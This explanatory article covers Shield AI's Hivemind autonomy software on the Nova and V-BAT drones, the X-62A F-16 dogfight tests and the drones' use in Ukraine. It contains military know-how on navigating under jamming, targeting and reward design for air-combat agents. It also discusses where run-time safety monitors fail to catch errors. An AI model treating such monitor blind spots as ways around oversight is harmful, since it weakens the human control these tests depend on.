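# Shield AI's Hivemind: software that flies military drones and an F-16 test aircraft

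## How Hivemind works, and its first use in the Nova quadcopter (2015 to 2023)

Hivemind is software that pilots aircraft and other vehicles without remote control, even where satellite navigation and radio links fail. Shield AI, a private defence company in San Diego, makes it and sells tools that other manufacturers use to build and test their own versions. The company first flew Hivemind on Nova, a small four-rotor drone that searched buildings ahead of soldiers. It later moved the software to the V-BAT, a larger surveillance drone, and to jets, including a modified F-16. On Nova, Hivemind flew the drone and did some of the work of finding targets. Nova was a scout, so the soldiers following it made any decision to use force.

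### Origins

Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded Shield AI in 2015 with his brother Ryan, an engineer who had sold a wireless charging invention to Qualcomm, and with Andrew Reiter. In a New York Times report carried by the Times Free Press in November 2023, Brandon Tseng traced the idea to a practice raid in Mississippi, where a slug of paint hit him in the face and his instructor told him he was dead. He had no way to know the shot was coming, and his team had no more warning when it cleared real buildings in Afghanistan.

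The Pentagon described the problem in much the same terms as the company's founder. *Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drone*, a catalogue entry from the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that buys from technology start-ups, lists caves, underground facilities and multi-storey hotels as places where troops must clear rooms without knowing what is inside. The unit was Shield AI's first government customer. An Army contracting office awarded the company $1 million in August 2016 for a nine-month prototype, on behalf of the unit and of Naval Special Warfare Command, which runs the SEALs, according to the award notice preserved in SAM Daily's *DIUx Prototype Project* (2016). HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows an end date extended from May 2017 to April 2022 and about $22.2 million committed.

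The founders wanted military work from the start. Mathews (2025) reports in a Fortune profile, *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, that they turned down an early $5 million investment because the investor wanted a commercial business.

### From sensors to motors

*Delivering Hivemind* (Burtness, 2023), a post by a Shield AI program manager, divides the on-board software into perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings; cognition, which chooses what to do; and action, which carries it out. The system also includes an interface for the human operator and a set of testing tools. The fullest public account of how Hivemind worked on Nova is *Autonomy for the World*, a case study that a Shield AI engineering manager published in January 2025. It covers Nova 2, the second version of the drone, in enough detail to reconstruct fairly completely what happens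 when the drone enters an unlit house.

The drone first has to sense its surroundings. Nova 1 did this with a single camera and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The lidar scanned only a flat slice of the room. Nova 2 replaced both with 15 cameras, some of which record depth as well as colour. In complete darkness, its lamps light the room in infrared, which people cannot see.

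The software uses the images to work out where the drone is, how fast it is moving and which way it is pointing, a task called state estimation. An early version with one colour camera and one depth camera often failed where there was little visual detail, as in front of a bare wall. The finished version used four colour-and-depth cameras and five depth cameras, and updated its estimate ten times a second.

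Nova 2 mapped its surroundings by dividing space into cubes five centimetres across and recording which were empty and which were solid. A cubic metre contains 8,000 of these cubes, and a modest bedroom about 400,000. The drone moved finished portions of the map to storage so that it could cover large buildings. The operator saw a simpler map, made of horizontal slices that looked like a floor plan.

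The drone then has to choose where to go. A common method in robotics is to fly to the nearest frontier, the border between mapped and unknown space. Shield AI's engineers used this method on flat floor plans but found that it did not scale to three dimensions, where every table and shelf creates new borders. For Nova 2, they had the software sample many possible viewpoints, estimate how much unseen space the cameras would cover from each, and pick one of the highest-ranked.

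Two planners work out how to get there. One lays out the overall route twice a second, and the other adjusts the next stretch of flight 20 times a second to avoid obstacles. Early prototypes completed only one or two planning cycles every ten seconds, so a drone flying at an assumed two metres per second would travel 10 to 20 metres between plans. At 20 cycles a second, it travels ten centimetres. A controller then turns the planned path into motor commands and compensates for disturbances such as wind or a chipped propeller.

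All of this computing happens on board, so losing the radio link does not stop the flight, but the soldiers outside lose the live video, the map and the ability to give new orders. Burtness writes that people supply the drone's intent and can always re-task it, but re-tasking requires a link. Neither Burtness nor the Nova 2 study explains whether a drone that loses its link finishes the search, flies back into radio range or lands.

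The Times Free Press reported that Nova 2 sometimes flew into shower curtains because air from its propellers moved the fabric and confused the software. Shield AI says that a poor choice of disk once froze every critical process for a second every 80 to 100 seconds, and that desert heat forced the drone to track fewer visual features. Glass and long tunnels also remained difficult for the drone.

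Much of this is conventional robotics. Burtness describes state estimation as optimisation, which means finding the position that best fits all the sensor readings. Viewpoint sampling and adaptive motor control are also methods that engineers write and tune by hand. Nova 2 very probably recognised people and doorways with a trained neural network, as nearly all modern object detectors do, although the method is not named in the case study. Burtness says only that Hivemind uses artificial intelligence "in key areas", without listing them. He also says the full cycle runs hundreds of times a second, but that does not fit the planning rates published for Nova 2 and could at most describe the innermost motor control.

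Shield AI has worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward, mainly for aircraft other than the Nova. Shield AI (2020) announced a contract to apply it to teams of fixed-wing drones flying without GPS, and the company later bought Heron Systems, which made the dogfighting agents used in the F-16 tests. For a Navy contract, Shield AI (2024) described combining reinforcement learning with expert systems, which are collections of hand-written rules. The company has not published the details outsiders would need to judge this work, such as the training data or how often the detector mistakes an object for a person.

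### Drift, and how to correct it

Nova had no satellite signal indoors, so it had to measure its own movement. Visual odometry does this with cameras. The software picks out distinctive points in one image, such as the corner of a door frame, and finds the same points in the next. Points close to the drone shift much more between images than distant ones. The software calculates the movement and rotation that best explain these shifts, then adds up thousands of such small movements to work out the drone's position relative to its starting point. Nova 2 also carried an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation.

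The drone adds each movement to its last estimated position, so any error carries forward through the flight. Random errors partly cancel, and their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, but a consistent error does not cancel. If the depth cameras read 1% long, the estimated distance is 1% long however far the drone flies. A heading error produces a sideways error equal to the distance flown times the sine of the angle, or about 1.7% of the distance for one degree. Shield AI's engineers found that electric currents inside Nova 2 could throw its compass off by more than 20 degrees before they corrected for them. Without that correction or data from another sensor, the drone would be more than three metres to the side after ten metres of flight.

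Suppose an aircraft's position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown. After 100 metres of corridors, the estimate is off by one metre, about the width of a doorway. After 60 miles, it is off by 0.6 miles, nearly a kilometre, unless the aircraft can recognise landmarks on the way and compare them with a map. The 1% figure is illustrative; the Nova 2 study contains no measured drift rate.

Inside a building, the software can correct the position error that has built up because the drone keeps coming back through the same hallway. When the software recognises the hallway, it compares the drone's estimated position with the known one and corrects the position and the map together, a step that engineers call loop closure. An aircraft on a long outward flight does not pass the same place twice, so it has to match the ground below against stored images or find some other outside reference,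 and over open water there may be none. Brandon Tseng told Janes that the inside of a building is a small version of an electronic warfare battlefield. The comparison is fair for lost signals but less helpful for distance, which is why the V-BAT's later jamming trials in Ukraine were a new test.

### Safety limits and teams of aircraft

On larger aircraft, Hivemind usually sits one level higher than it did on Nova. Christian Gutierrez, the company's head of Hivemind engineering, told Hunter (2024), in *Shield AI Looks To Unleash Its Hivemind Autonomy Software On Multiple Platforms*, that the aircraft's own autopilot keeps it in the air, while Hivemind commands the autopilot to bank, climb or manoeuvre as the mission requires.

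Engineers cannot test such software in every situation it might meet, so they add run-time assurance. A separate, much simpler program checks the aircraft against a short list of limits, such as a minimum altitude or a boundary on the map. When the autonomy software is about to break a limit, this monitor overrides it and flies a recovery manoeuvre that engineers have tested on its own. The monitor must act early enough for the recovery to work. If an aircraft is descending at 20 metres per second and needs three seconds to level out (again invented figures), it can lose up to 60 metres, so the monitor must step in at least 60 metres above the minimum altitude.

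Shield AI's product page *Hivemind Solutions* advertises monitoring components that follow ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for this technique. But when asked about the future in October 2024, Gutierrez said his team was still working on an arbitrator, a "third voter", that would keep an aircraft within its mission limits when it had no communications.

A monitor of this kind detects only violations of the limits on its list. It can miss an aircraft mistaking a farm truck for a military one, because that mistake doesn't break an altitude limit. If it relies on the same drifting position estimate as the software it supervises, an aircraft whose estimate is 0.6 miles off can also cross a map boundary without triggering the monitor.

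When several aircraft fly together, they also have to divide the work. Shield AI's first product for this was V-BAT Teams, which it launched in October 2023 (Shield AI, 2023). Each V-BAT carries its own copy of Hivemind on an Nvidia processor module in the payload bay. Willy Logan, then the company's director of engineering, described how the system works in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Hivemind and V-BAT*. An operator sets a task, such as finding a target in a given area. Hivemind places the waypoints, builds a map from the sensor data and plans the task for one or more aircraft. When the recognition software flags a possible target, it sends the information to the operator, who decides on the next task.

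Logan did not say how the copies divide the search area. In the usual approach, the aircraft continually share their positions, planned routes and observations. If every copy has the same information and applies the same rule for dividing the area, they all arrive at the same division, and the team needs no leader. When messages are lost, the copies' divisions no longer match, and two aircraft may search the same strip while the next one goes unsearched.

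Radio capacity was the first problem. In an early test, three V-BATs exchanged too much data and were "bludgeoning the available bandwidth", a Shield AI engineer told the Times Free Press. The company adjusted the system. The newspaper's reporter later watched three V-BATs search for ground fires in North Dakota. Human pilots flew them remotely at first, then handed over to Hivemind, which kept the aircraft clear of one another and of no-fly zones. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a later flight in which a V-BAT relayed radio signals for several smaller Hornet drones.

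The advertised team size was somewhat larger than the one demonstrated. DroneDJ (2023) wrote that one operator could command "a minimum of four" V-BATs. In its launch statement, the company said that teams would start at four and double in size every year. Six weeks earlier, Shield AI (2023) had announced a demonstration with three, the final milestone of an Air Force development programme. At that time, according to the Times, most of the Marine Corps's V-BATs flew without AI.

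### Nova in service

Shield AI says Nova was first deployed in 2018. In a LinkedIn post, the company said US and allied special operations forces have used the drone in combat since then, a claim Janes repeats. Federal contract records confirm that the Pentagon paid for the drone's development over several years, but they contain nothing about how it performed on raids.

Accounts differ on Nova's best-known deployment. In a single sentence of a magazine profile, Mathews writes that Israeli forces used Nova in October 2023 to explore Hamas's tunnels under the Gaza Strip, but she gives no source. The Times Free Press, citing the company, reported only weeks after the events that Israeli forces were using Nova 2 to look for barricaded gunmen and civilian victims inside buildings. Shield AI itself later wrote of indoor reconnaissance and hostage rescue in Israel. These may be different missions,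 but both accounts of use in buildings come from the company. A detailed account of a tunnel flight would be useful because Shield AI's engineer conceded that Nova 2 had trouble keeping track of its position in places such as long tunnels. None of the three accounts gives the number of flights or mentions a drone getting lost or failing to detect a person.

By December 2025 Mathews was calling Nova "now-discontinued", but she did not say when it ended. Ryan Tseng's explanation to her was that the Defense Department spends relatively little on quadcopters, and that the company had turned to the V-BAT in 2021 by buying its maker.

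### The toolkit, and the Honeywell claim

Hivemind outlasted the drone because Shield AI had begun to sell it separately. Shield AI's *From Concept to Combat* (2024) describes a software development kit with ready-made autonomy components, reference designs and tools for simulation and testing. A manufacturer can license the kit, keep the standard parts for route planning or communication between aircraft, and add its own sensors and recognition models. Mathews reports that Singapore and South Korea are among the customers and that Hivemind brought in about 30% of the company's revenue in the year to March 2025.

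Shield AI promotes Hivemind as quick to integrate into new aircraft, and the integration times it gives have fallen steadily. In August 2024 the company said its latest integration took about 165 days from contract award to first flight. Three months later it gave 120 days for the Firejet, a jet-powered target drone, counted from the start of the project. If both figures refer to the same aircraft, the 45-day difference comes entirely from the choice of starting point. Defence Blog's *AI takes control of Avenger drone in live tests* relays a figure of twelve weeks for the MQ-20 Avenger, a large uncrewed jet, and MilitaryLeak (2026) relays one of less than 60 days for Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. The aircraft, tasks and starting points all differ, so the figures don't show how much faster the toolkit itself has become.

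The boldest figure, from October 2026, is that Honeywell Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, reached autonomous flight with Hivemind in six weeks instead of an estimated 54. Terrill (2026) reported it in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*, citing a joint statement by Honeywell and Shield AI. The figure is plausible, because Honeywell's team began training on Hivemind in late April and flew a small multirotor drone in mid-June, six to eight weeks later depending on the exact days.

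Nobody measured the 54 weeks. Defence Leaders' *Honeywell and Shield AI Fly Two-Aircraft Autonomous ISR Mission Near Phoenix* (2026) reports that Tom Schaefer, the Shield AI vice president in charge of the toolkit, said Honeywell's engineers had done in weeks what their leads expected to take a year. The baseline is therefore the customer's forecast, which the seller passed on. Neither report mentions a second Honeywell team that built the same thing without Hivemind, or an earlier Honeywell project that took 54 weeks. The toolkit may well have saved months of work, but the nine-to-one ratio compares a result with a forecast, so it doesn't establish how many months.

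At the official demonstration in July, the drone took off, followed a route, went around a no-fly zone and returned. Finding a target took three more months because Honeywell had to train its own recognition model. In October, a scout drone used that model to identify and track a target, and Hivemind passed the location to a second drone, which flew there and delivered a payload. Neither report identifies the payload or mentions whether a person approved the delivery. Certification is further off. When the two companies announced their partnership in July, Honeywell Aerospace (2026) described its share of the work as the certified foundation that regulators and fleet operators would need before they could trust such an aircraft. The six weeks of development did not include building that foundation.

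## The F-16 tests: from simulated dogfights to the X-62A (2020 to 2025)

Shield AI got its dogfighting software by buying Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, began Air Combat Evolution, a programme to automate close-range air combat and find out how far pilots would trust the automation. DARPA first held a simulated contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, which Heron won in August 2020. Shield AI (2021) announced the purchase the following July.

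### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest for DARPA. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes one-on-one gun fights in which agents, trained programs that choose an aircraft's manoeuvres, flew simulated F-16s. Eight teams entered, including Lockheed Martin and several small firms. In the first two rounds, the teams' agents fought the laboratory's own, which ranged from a target that flew straight and level to a program that had learned by fighting copies of itself. In later rounds, the teams' agents fought each other.

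Heron beat Lockheed in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who wore a virtual reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mostly with accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight.

In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the agency's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the AI had beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment". Lockheed's agent, which lost the final, also beat an Air Force weapons-course graduate 5-0. Two differently built agents got the same score, so the conditions of the contest probably had as much to do with the human's defeat as anything particular to Heron.

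### How reinforcement learning produces a dogfighter

Heron's method is not public, but *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) explains how Lockheed built the runner-up. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received a list of numbers that included its own speed, orientation and acceleration and the opponent's distance, bearing, speed and orientation. Neural networks turned the list into settings for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle.

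The simulated gun was a cone two degrees wide that extended from the aircraft's nose. An opponent inside the cone, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, lost health at a rate of (3,000 − d) / 2,500 per second, where d is the distance in feet. An opponent at 500 feet therefore lost health two and a half times as fast as one at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost the fight when its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet.

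An untrained agent almost never keeps a turning jet inside a two-degree cone, so it would learn little if damage were its only reward. Lockheed's engineers took advice from fighter pilots and added smaller rewards for pointing the nose at the opponent, getting behind it and closing in from there. They subtracted points when the opponent had the agent in its sights or when the agent flew too low.

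During training, one network (the critic) learns to predict how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation. A second network (the actor) shifts towards actions the critic predicts will earn more. Lockheed's version maximised the expected sum of r + αH over the fight, where r is the reward at each step, H measures how varied the agent's choices are, and α sets how much that variety counts. The H term keeps the agent trying different manoeuvres instead of settling on the first one that works. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away keeps about 60% of its value and a reward five seconds away about 8%, so the networks that handled the controls learned mainly from rewards in the next few seconds.

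Lockheed trained three of these specialists. One tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, and the other two attacked from any direction, including head-on. A fourth network chose which of the three to use, updating its choice ten times a second. The agent first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the engineers added earlier versions of itself and imitations of rival teams' agents, and they matched it more often against the opponents that beat it. The specialists took up to a month to train.

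Lockheed's agent picked up some unintended habits. In the final, it tended to break off inside 800 feet to set up its next attack, while Heron's agent kept attacking and won. The engineers had multiplied every aircraft's health by ten while training the two shooters, to give them more practice with the gun. Pope and colleagues suspect that this taught their agent to expect another chance to attack.

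They also found that identical networks gave answers that differed by about a millionth on different graphics chips. Over the course of a fight, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. Rounding the numbers fixed this. Engineers who move an agent from a training computer to an aircraft have to check for the same problem.

### What the simulation left out

The agents always had the opponent's exact position, free of sensor error, even when the opponent was behind them. DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. An icon in Banger's headset pointed towards the other aircraft when it left his view, but he still had to look, judge and react.

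Aiming was also easier than in a real jet. Fortune (2020) compared the simulated gun to a laser beam. A real cannon shell takes roughly half a second to cover 2,000 feet, so a pilot has to aim where the target will be.

To avoid collisions, human pilots in training may not close within 500 feet or make head-on gun attacks, so they could not have practised Heron's best tactic in the air. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) likened the matches to "playing chicken". The scoring that Pope and colleagues describe had no penalty for a near-collision, and neither did the training of Lockheed's two shooters. Damage rose as the aircraft got closer, so the scoring rewarded an agent for flying straight at its opponent while firing.

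### How an agent flies the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force rebuilt to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Every F-16 relies on a computer to keep it stable and to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. On the X-62A, an agent can supply the stick, rudder and throttle commands in place of the pilot. Que Harris, Lockheed's lead flight controls engineer for the jet, explained in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that agents send commands as if to a simulated model of the aircraft. An agent trained in simulation can therefore move to the jet without learning a new set of controls.

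The agent still didn't have to find its opponent. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the X-62A's agents got the data they needed from the adversary rather than from sensors. They received fewer than 100 values, while real sensors can produce megabits per second. The weapons were simulated. The flights therefore tested flying and manoeuvring for a shot, but not detecting a target or releasing a weapon.

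Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time. The jet also had automatic "safety trips", a form of run-time assurance, to keep the agent inside its flight envelope and away from the ground and other aircraft. According to Shield AI, the conditions for calling off a fight included descending below 10,000 feet, ten times the simulator's minimum altitude, and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

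### The Air Combat Evolution flights

Agents first flew the jet in December 2022, against simulated opponents. DARPA's programme and a separate Air Force project on longer-range combat shared 12 flights that month, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran Air Combat Evolution by then, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations.

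*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force release (Kohler, 2024), reports that the programme had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023. The number of changed lines shows how quickly the engineers could revise their work, but it doesn't measure how well the agents fought. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Defense One that his team had loaded changes while the jet waited to take off and had switched between versions of an agent in flight (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*).

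In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Air Force doesn't specify whether that was the speed of one jet or the rate at which the two were closing, but it was probably the closing rate, which would mean about 600 miles per hour each. At that rate, two aircraft on a collision course would close a 2,000-foot gap in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

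The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during these dogfights, and an official in a DARPA video said the agents broke no training rules. Both statements come from the organisations that ran the tests. Neither includes how often the automatic trips activated, which would better show how close the agents came to their limits.

Shield AI says Heron's style needed work before it suited a real aircraft. On early flights, pilots found the company's agent too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. The company says precision and safety improved at the next tests but gives no figures.

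DARPA withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security reasons". Hefron told reporters that the purpose of the tests was to show that such agents could be tested safely. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. He was describing a DARPA briefing and did not make clear whether he meant simulated or real flights. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's co-founder, told The War Zone that the company's fighter pilot software wins 99.9% of its engagements, but he didn't say against whom or how many of them took place in the air. Shield AI says its agents go through millions of simulated dogfights a day in training, so the figure probably rests mostly on simulation.

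Before an agent could fly live, Shield AI required it to win more than 90% of the fights it began on the attack and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. The company has published this standard but has not released scores from the live flights.

Kohler described the flights as the first use of machine learning in flight-critical systems. Valpiani said in the DARPA video that neither civil nor military authorities had a process for certifying such software for ordinary service, partly because engineers can't fully explain what a trained network will do.

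### Whose software flew, and the flight with Kendall

Hivemind made only some of these flights. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four suppliers whose agents flew the X-62A in December 2022: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory. Search adds a joint team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which trained an agent of a different design and flew it within six months. None of the official accounts gives each team's share of the 21 flights or identifies the agent that first fought the crewed F-16.

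The X-62A's best-known flight took place on 2 May 2024 over Edwards Air Force Base in California and lasted about an hour. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat, with a safety pilot behind him, while the jet flew a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024), an eyewitness report for the Associated Press, describes speeds above 550 miles per hour, turns at five times the force of gravity and passes within 1,000 feet, about the minimum separation that Shield AI gives. Kendall later said he had started the automation with a button on his stick in "about 10 or a dozen different situations", so the agent flew a series of planned engagements rather than one long fight.

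*Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall* (Easley, 2024) credits Kendall's flight to a Shield AI agent, based on an interview with Brett Darcey, an executive at the company. Darcey called the agent a direct descendant of the one that won the contest for Heron. But Shield AI told The Aviationist, for *AI Agents in Action* (2024), that it was "one of the companies" whose agent flew that day. The Air Force's account, Hatch and Kozaitis's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, does not name the makers of the "live agents" aboard.

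Shield AI's software very probably flew with Kendall, since the company has said so repeatedly and nobody in these accounts disputes it. Shield AI has also said that at least one other company's agent flew. The public record doesn't show who made the others or how many of the dozen set-ups each one handled. Shield AI also told The Aviationist that DARPA had chosen it as the only AI company for the programme's final phase, which the official accounts neither confirm nor contradict.

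The agent was also very different from the software that searched buildings on Nova. Its job was to work out what the adversary was doing and put the jet in a position that was safe and good for a shot. Darcey said it "wasn't even built to fly from point A to point B". To use the agent for other missions, Shield AI split it into modules that engineers can combine with new ones, for example to meet a tanker after a fight. Darcey said the difficulties came where one module hands over to another.

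Later work on the X-62A has begun to address the gap in sensing, but the software has not been publicly credited to Shield AI. In April 2026 an agent used live data from a Lockheed infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026), which does not name the agent's maker. Army Recognition describes separate missile-evasion tests, announced in February 2026, that used an agent from Lockheed's Skunk Works division. The Air Force also plans to fit a PhantomStrike radar, which Defense News (2025) called a major part of the jet's upgrade, but had not done so as of August 2026.

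### Uncrewed jets

Shield AI has meanwhile moved Hivemind to jets with no cockpit, and so no safety pilot on board to take the controls. The first was Kratos's Firejet target drone. The War Zone's *Shield AI’s Hivemind Demonstrates Collaborative Autonomy In Firejet Drones Flight Test*, a sponsored article, describes a flight by two Firejets. People launched and recovered the drones by remote control, and Hivemind flew the turns and the formation in between. Defence Blog reported that Hivemind also flew the much larger MQ-20 Avenger. The Avenger flights show that the software can move to a combat-sized aircraft, but not that it can win a fight in one.

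The Navy tests went further into tactics. They used the BQM-177A, another Kratos target drone, which gives ships and aircraft a fast target to shoot at. In August 2025 two of them flew over the Navy's test range at Point Mugu, California. According to Janes, one tested the control software that Hivemind depends on, and the other added some autonomous behaviours. In December Hivemind flew two together and, according to a company release carried by ASDNews (2026), they defended assigned patrol areas against adversaries that tried to break through or attack friendly forces.

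Only the two drones were actually flying. They worked with a "virtual" F-18, which in military usage normally means a simulator with a person at the controls, against "constructive", or computer-generated, adversaries. Unlike in the X-62A dogfights, the aircraft had no crew aboard, and the software had to coordinate with a second aircraft and defend an area. However, there was no live human opponent, who had made the 2023 flights hard to predict. The release mentions no jamming or weapons and does not report how many intruders the pair stopped. The drones' sensors could not have detected simulated adversaries, so the simulation had to supply the adversaries' positions, much as the X-62A's agents had received their opponent's position.

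## The V-BAT in Ukraine, and its crashes and injuries (2021 to 2026)

Shield AI acquired the V-BAT in 2021 by buying its developer, Martin UAV. The V-BAT is a surveillance drone about nine feet tall that takes off and lands standing on its tail, so it needs no runway and can fly from a ship. A propeller inside a ring-shaped duct at the tail provides the thrust. Blenkin (2026), in *Shield AI V-Bat demonstrates vertical rise*, describes one rising from a field in New South Wales, sounding like a petrol lawnmower, then tilting into level flight. According to Mathews, the V-BAT costs about $1 million, can reach 18,000 feet and can fly for 13 hours. Shield AI's own crews fly the aircraft under nearly all of the company's US military contracts.

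### Why the first V-BATs failed

Jamming can block the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position and the radio link to its pilot. Ukraine was losing at least 10,000 drones a month to electronic warfare by October 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal report *American Drone Startup Notches Rare Victory in Ukraine* (Somerville, 2024). American companies had sent hundreds of drones, hoping to prove them in combat, but most flew off course, fell out of the sky or struggled to take off.

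The first V-BATs that Shield AI donated did no better. Nathan Michael, the company's chief technology officer, told Mathews that these drones flew without Hivemind and could not operate where an enemy might jam GPS or communications.

Skydio, another American drone maker, had similar trouble. Its first drones in Ukraine performed badly because of their radios, an executive told the House Armed Services Committee in a hearing published as *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026). Within days, Skydio's engineers wrote software that made the radio hop between frequencies, which helped preserve the pilot's link. Shield AI instead spent about eight months building Hivemind into the V-BAT so that the aircraft could keep flying without a link or GPS. Somerville writes that Hivemind steers with the help of internal maps. It may use them to correct the drift in visual odometry, but Shield AI has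 not explained the method.

Mathews places the eight months of work in 2024, but Ukrainian forces were already testing the aircraft that June, so the work must have started in 2023 or continued during the trials.

### The trials of summer 2024

The June test took place at a range west of Kyiv. Seven jammers ran at full power for two days and the V-BAT kept flying, according to Ukrainian testers and a Ukrainian military document cited by Somerville. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, said in Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024) that the aircraft came within 1,000 metres of the jammers with no effect. Defense One also obtained a June report from the Ukrainian military that found the V-BAT could work under heavy jamming in ways other drones could not. Mathews later reviewed Ukrainian documents that described both of that summer's trials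 as successful.

The jamming test is the best-supported part of the V-BAT's record because the evidence includes the Ukrainian military's own documents. However, none of the three outlets reports how far the aircraft's estimated position was from its true one. The size of that error matters because a drone can stay in the air for two days of testing and still estimate its position too inaccurately to direct artillery.

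Tseng said that sceptics in NATO and the United States were not convinced by the June results and insisted on a trial against the enemy. The trial took place in August near Dnipro, after Russian jamming had disabled a Ukrainian special operations group's reconnaissance drones. The group launched a V-BAT, which flew deep into Russian-held territory and located Buk surface-to-air missile launchers. Ukrainian forces then hit the launchers with rockets from HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket system.

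Accounts differ on the distance flown and the number of missile systems. Somerville reports a flight of more than 60 miles and a single missile system. Tseng told Defense One that the V-BAT took off 40 kilometres behind the front and flew 100 kilometres beyond it, about 87 miles one way, and mentioned 11 Buks. Rozouvan's Janes report, *Shield AI's V-BAT UAS operational in Ukraine since August 2024*, cites the company and also puts the launchers about 100 kilometres behind the front. The accounts are probably compatible, because the 60 miles may be only the part of the flight beyond the front, and one Buk system consists of several vehicles.

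Tseng said he witnessed the operation, and the documents Mathews saw support the reported outcome. The Ukrainian pilot Somerville quoted, call sign Kord, said the V-BAT "feels like a good drone for battle", but his published remarks do not mention the strike.

### What the software did on the August mission

The special operators launched the aircraft and presumably told it where to search, and Hivemind flew it. With GPS and most radios jammed, the software had to hold the course and keep track of the aircraft's position.

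It is unclear from the published accounts whether the V-BAT's recognition software flagged the Buk launchers or a person spotted them in the images. Somerville writes that the aircraft can identify targets without a remote pilot. Its endurance helped in either case. Tseng said the V-BAT could watch an area for eight hours or more, compared with 10 or 15 minutes for Ukraine's other long-range systems.

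The V-BAT then needed a radio link to send back what it had seen. Somerville said "most radios" would not work, which implies that some did. Tseng described relaying data under jamming as a central part of the test, but he did not say which link carried the data.

The coordinates also had to be accurate. A drone normally locates a target by adding the direction and distance measured from its camera to its own estimated position, so any error in that position carries over to the target. Pointing the camera one degree off adds an error of about 87 metres at an assumed distance of five kilometres. Uncorrected drift in the aircraft's position estimate over such a long flight could have added a much larger error. The successful strike suggests that the aircraft corrected this drift on the way, or that somebody matched its images to a map and read the coordinates from there.

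In Tseng's account, the V-BAT found the launchers, and the Ukrainians then decided to fire and called in the rockets. The rockets burst in the air and spread fragments over an area, so a small error in the coordinates mattered less. Their guidance may also have been a weak point. A month later, Tseng told the House Armed Services Committee, in an answer about HIMARS, that rounds relying mainly on GPS rarely hit their targets in Ukraine.

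The V-BAT scouted on this mission, as Nova had done inside buildings. Tseng told Defense One that the next step was to put missiles on the drone itself. He said a V-BAT had already launched the Hatchet, a laser-guided munition made by Northrop Grumman.

### Service in Ukraine since the trials

Shield AI told Janes that the V-BAT had been operational in Ukraine since August 2024 and had later flown over the Black Sea. By January 2025 Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch responsible for drones, were operating it. The company did not tell Janes how the aircraft navigated over the sea, where there are few landmarks for cameras to detect, or whether Russia jammed those flights.

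Shield AI (2025) announced in April 2025 that its Kyiv team had completed more than 130 sorties, including training. By December the company was using a different measure, telling Mathews of more than 35 missions and more than 200 Russian targets identified during 2025. These company figures are the latest totals, and Shield AI has not published how many of the 200 targets Ukrainian forces then attacked. Mathews also writes that Shield AI's drones have helped destroy some $400 million worth of Russian weapons, but she gives no source.

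In April 2025, Mathews reports, a V-BAT flew a two-day mission about 80 kilometres into Russian-held territory south of Zaporizhzhia. It identified two headquarters and barracks from which Russian crews were flying small attack drones by live video, then helped Ukrainian forces destroy them. The V-BAT can stay airborne for only 13 hours, so the mission must have needed at least two flights.

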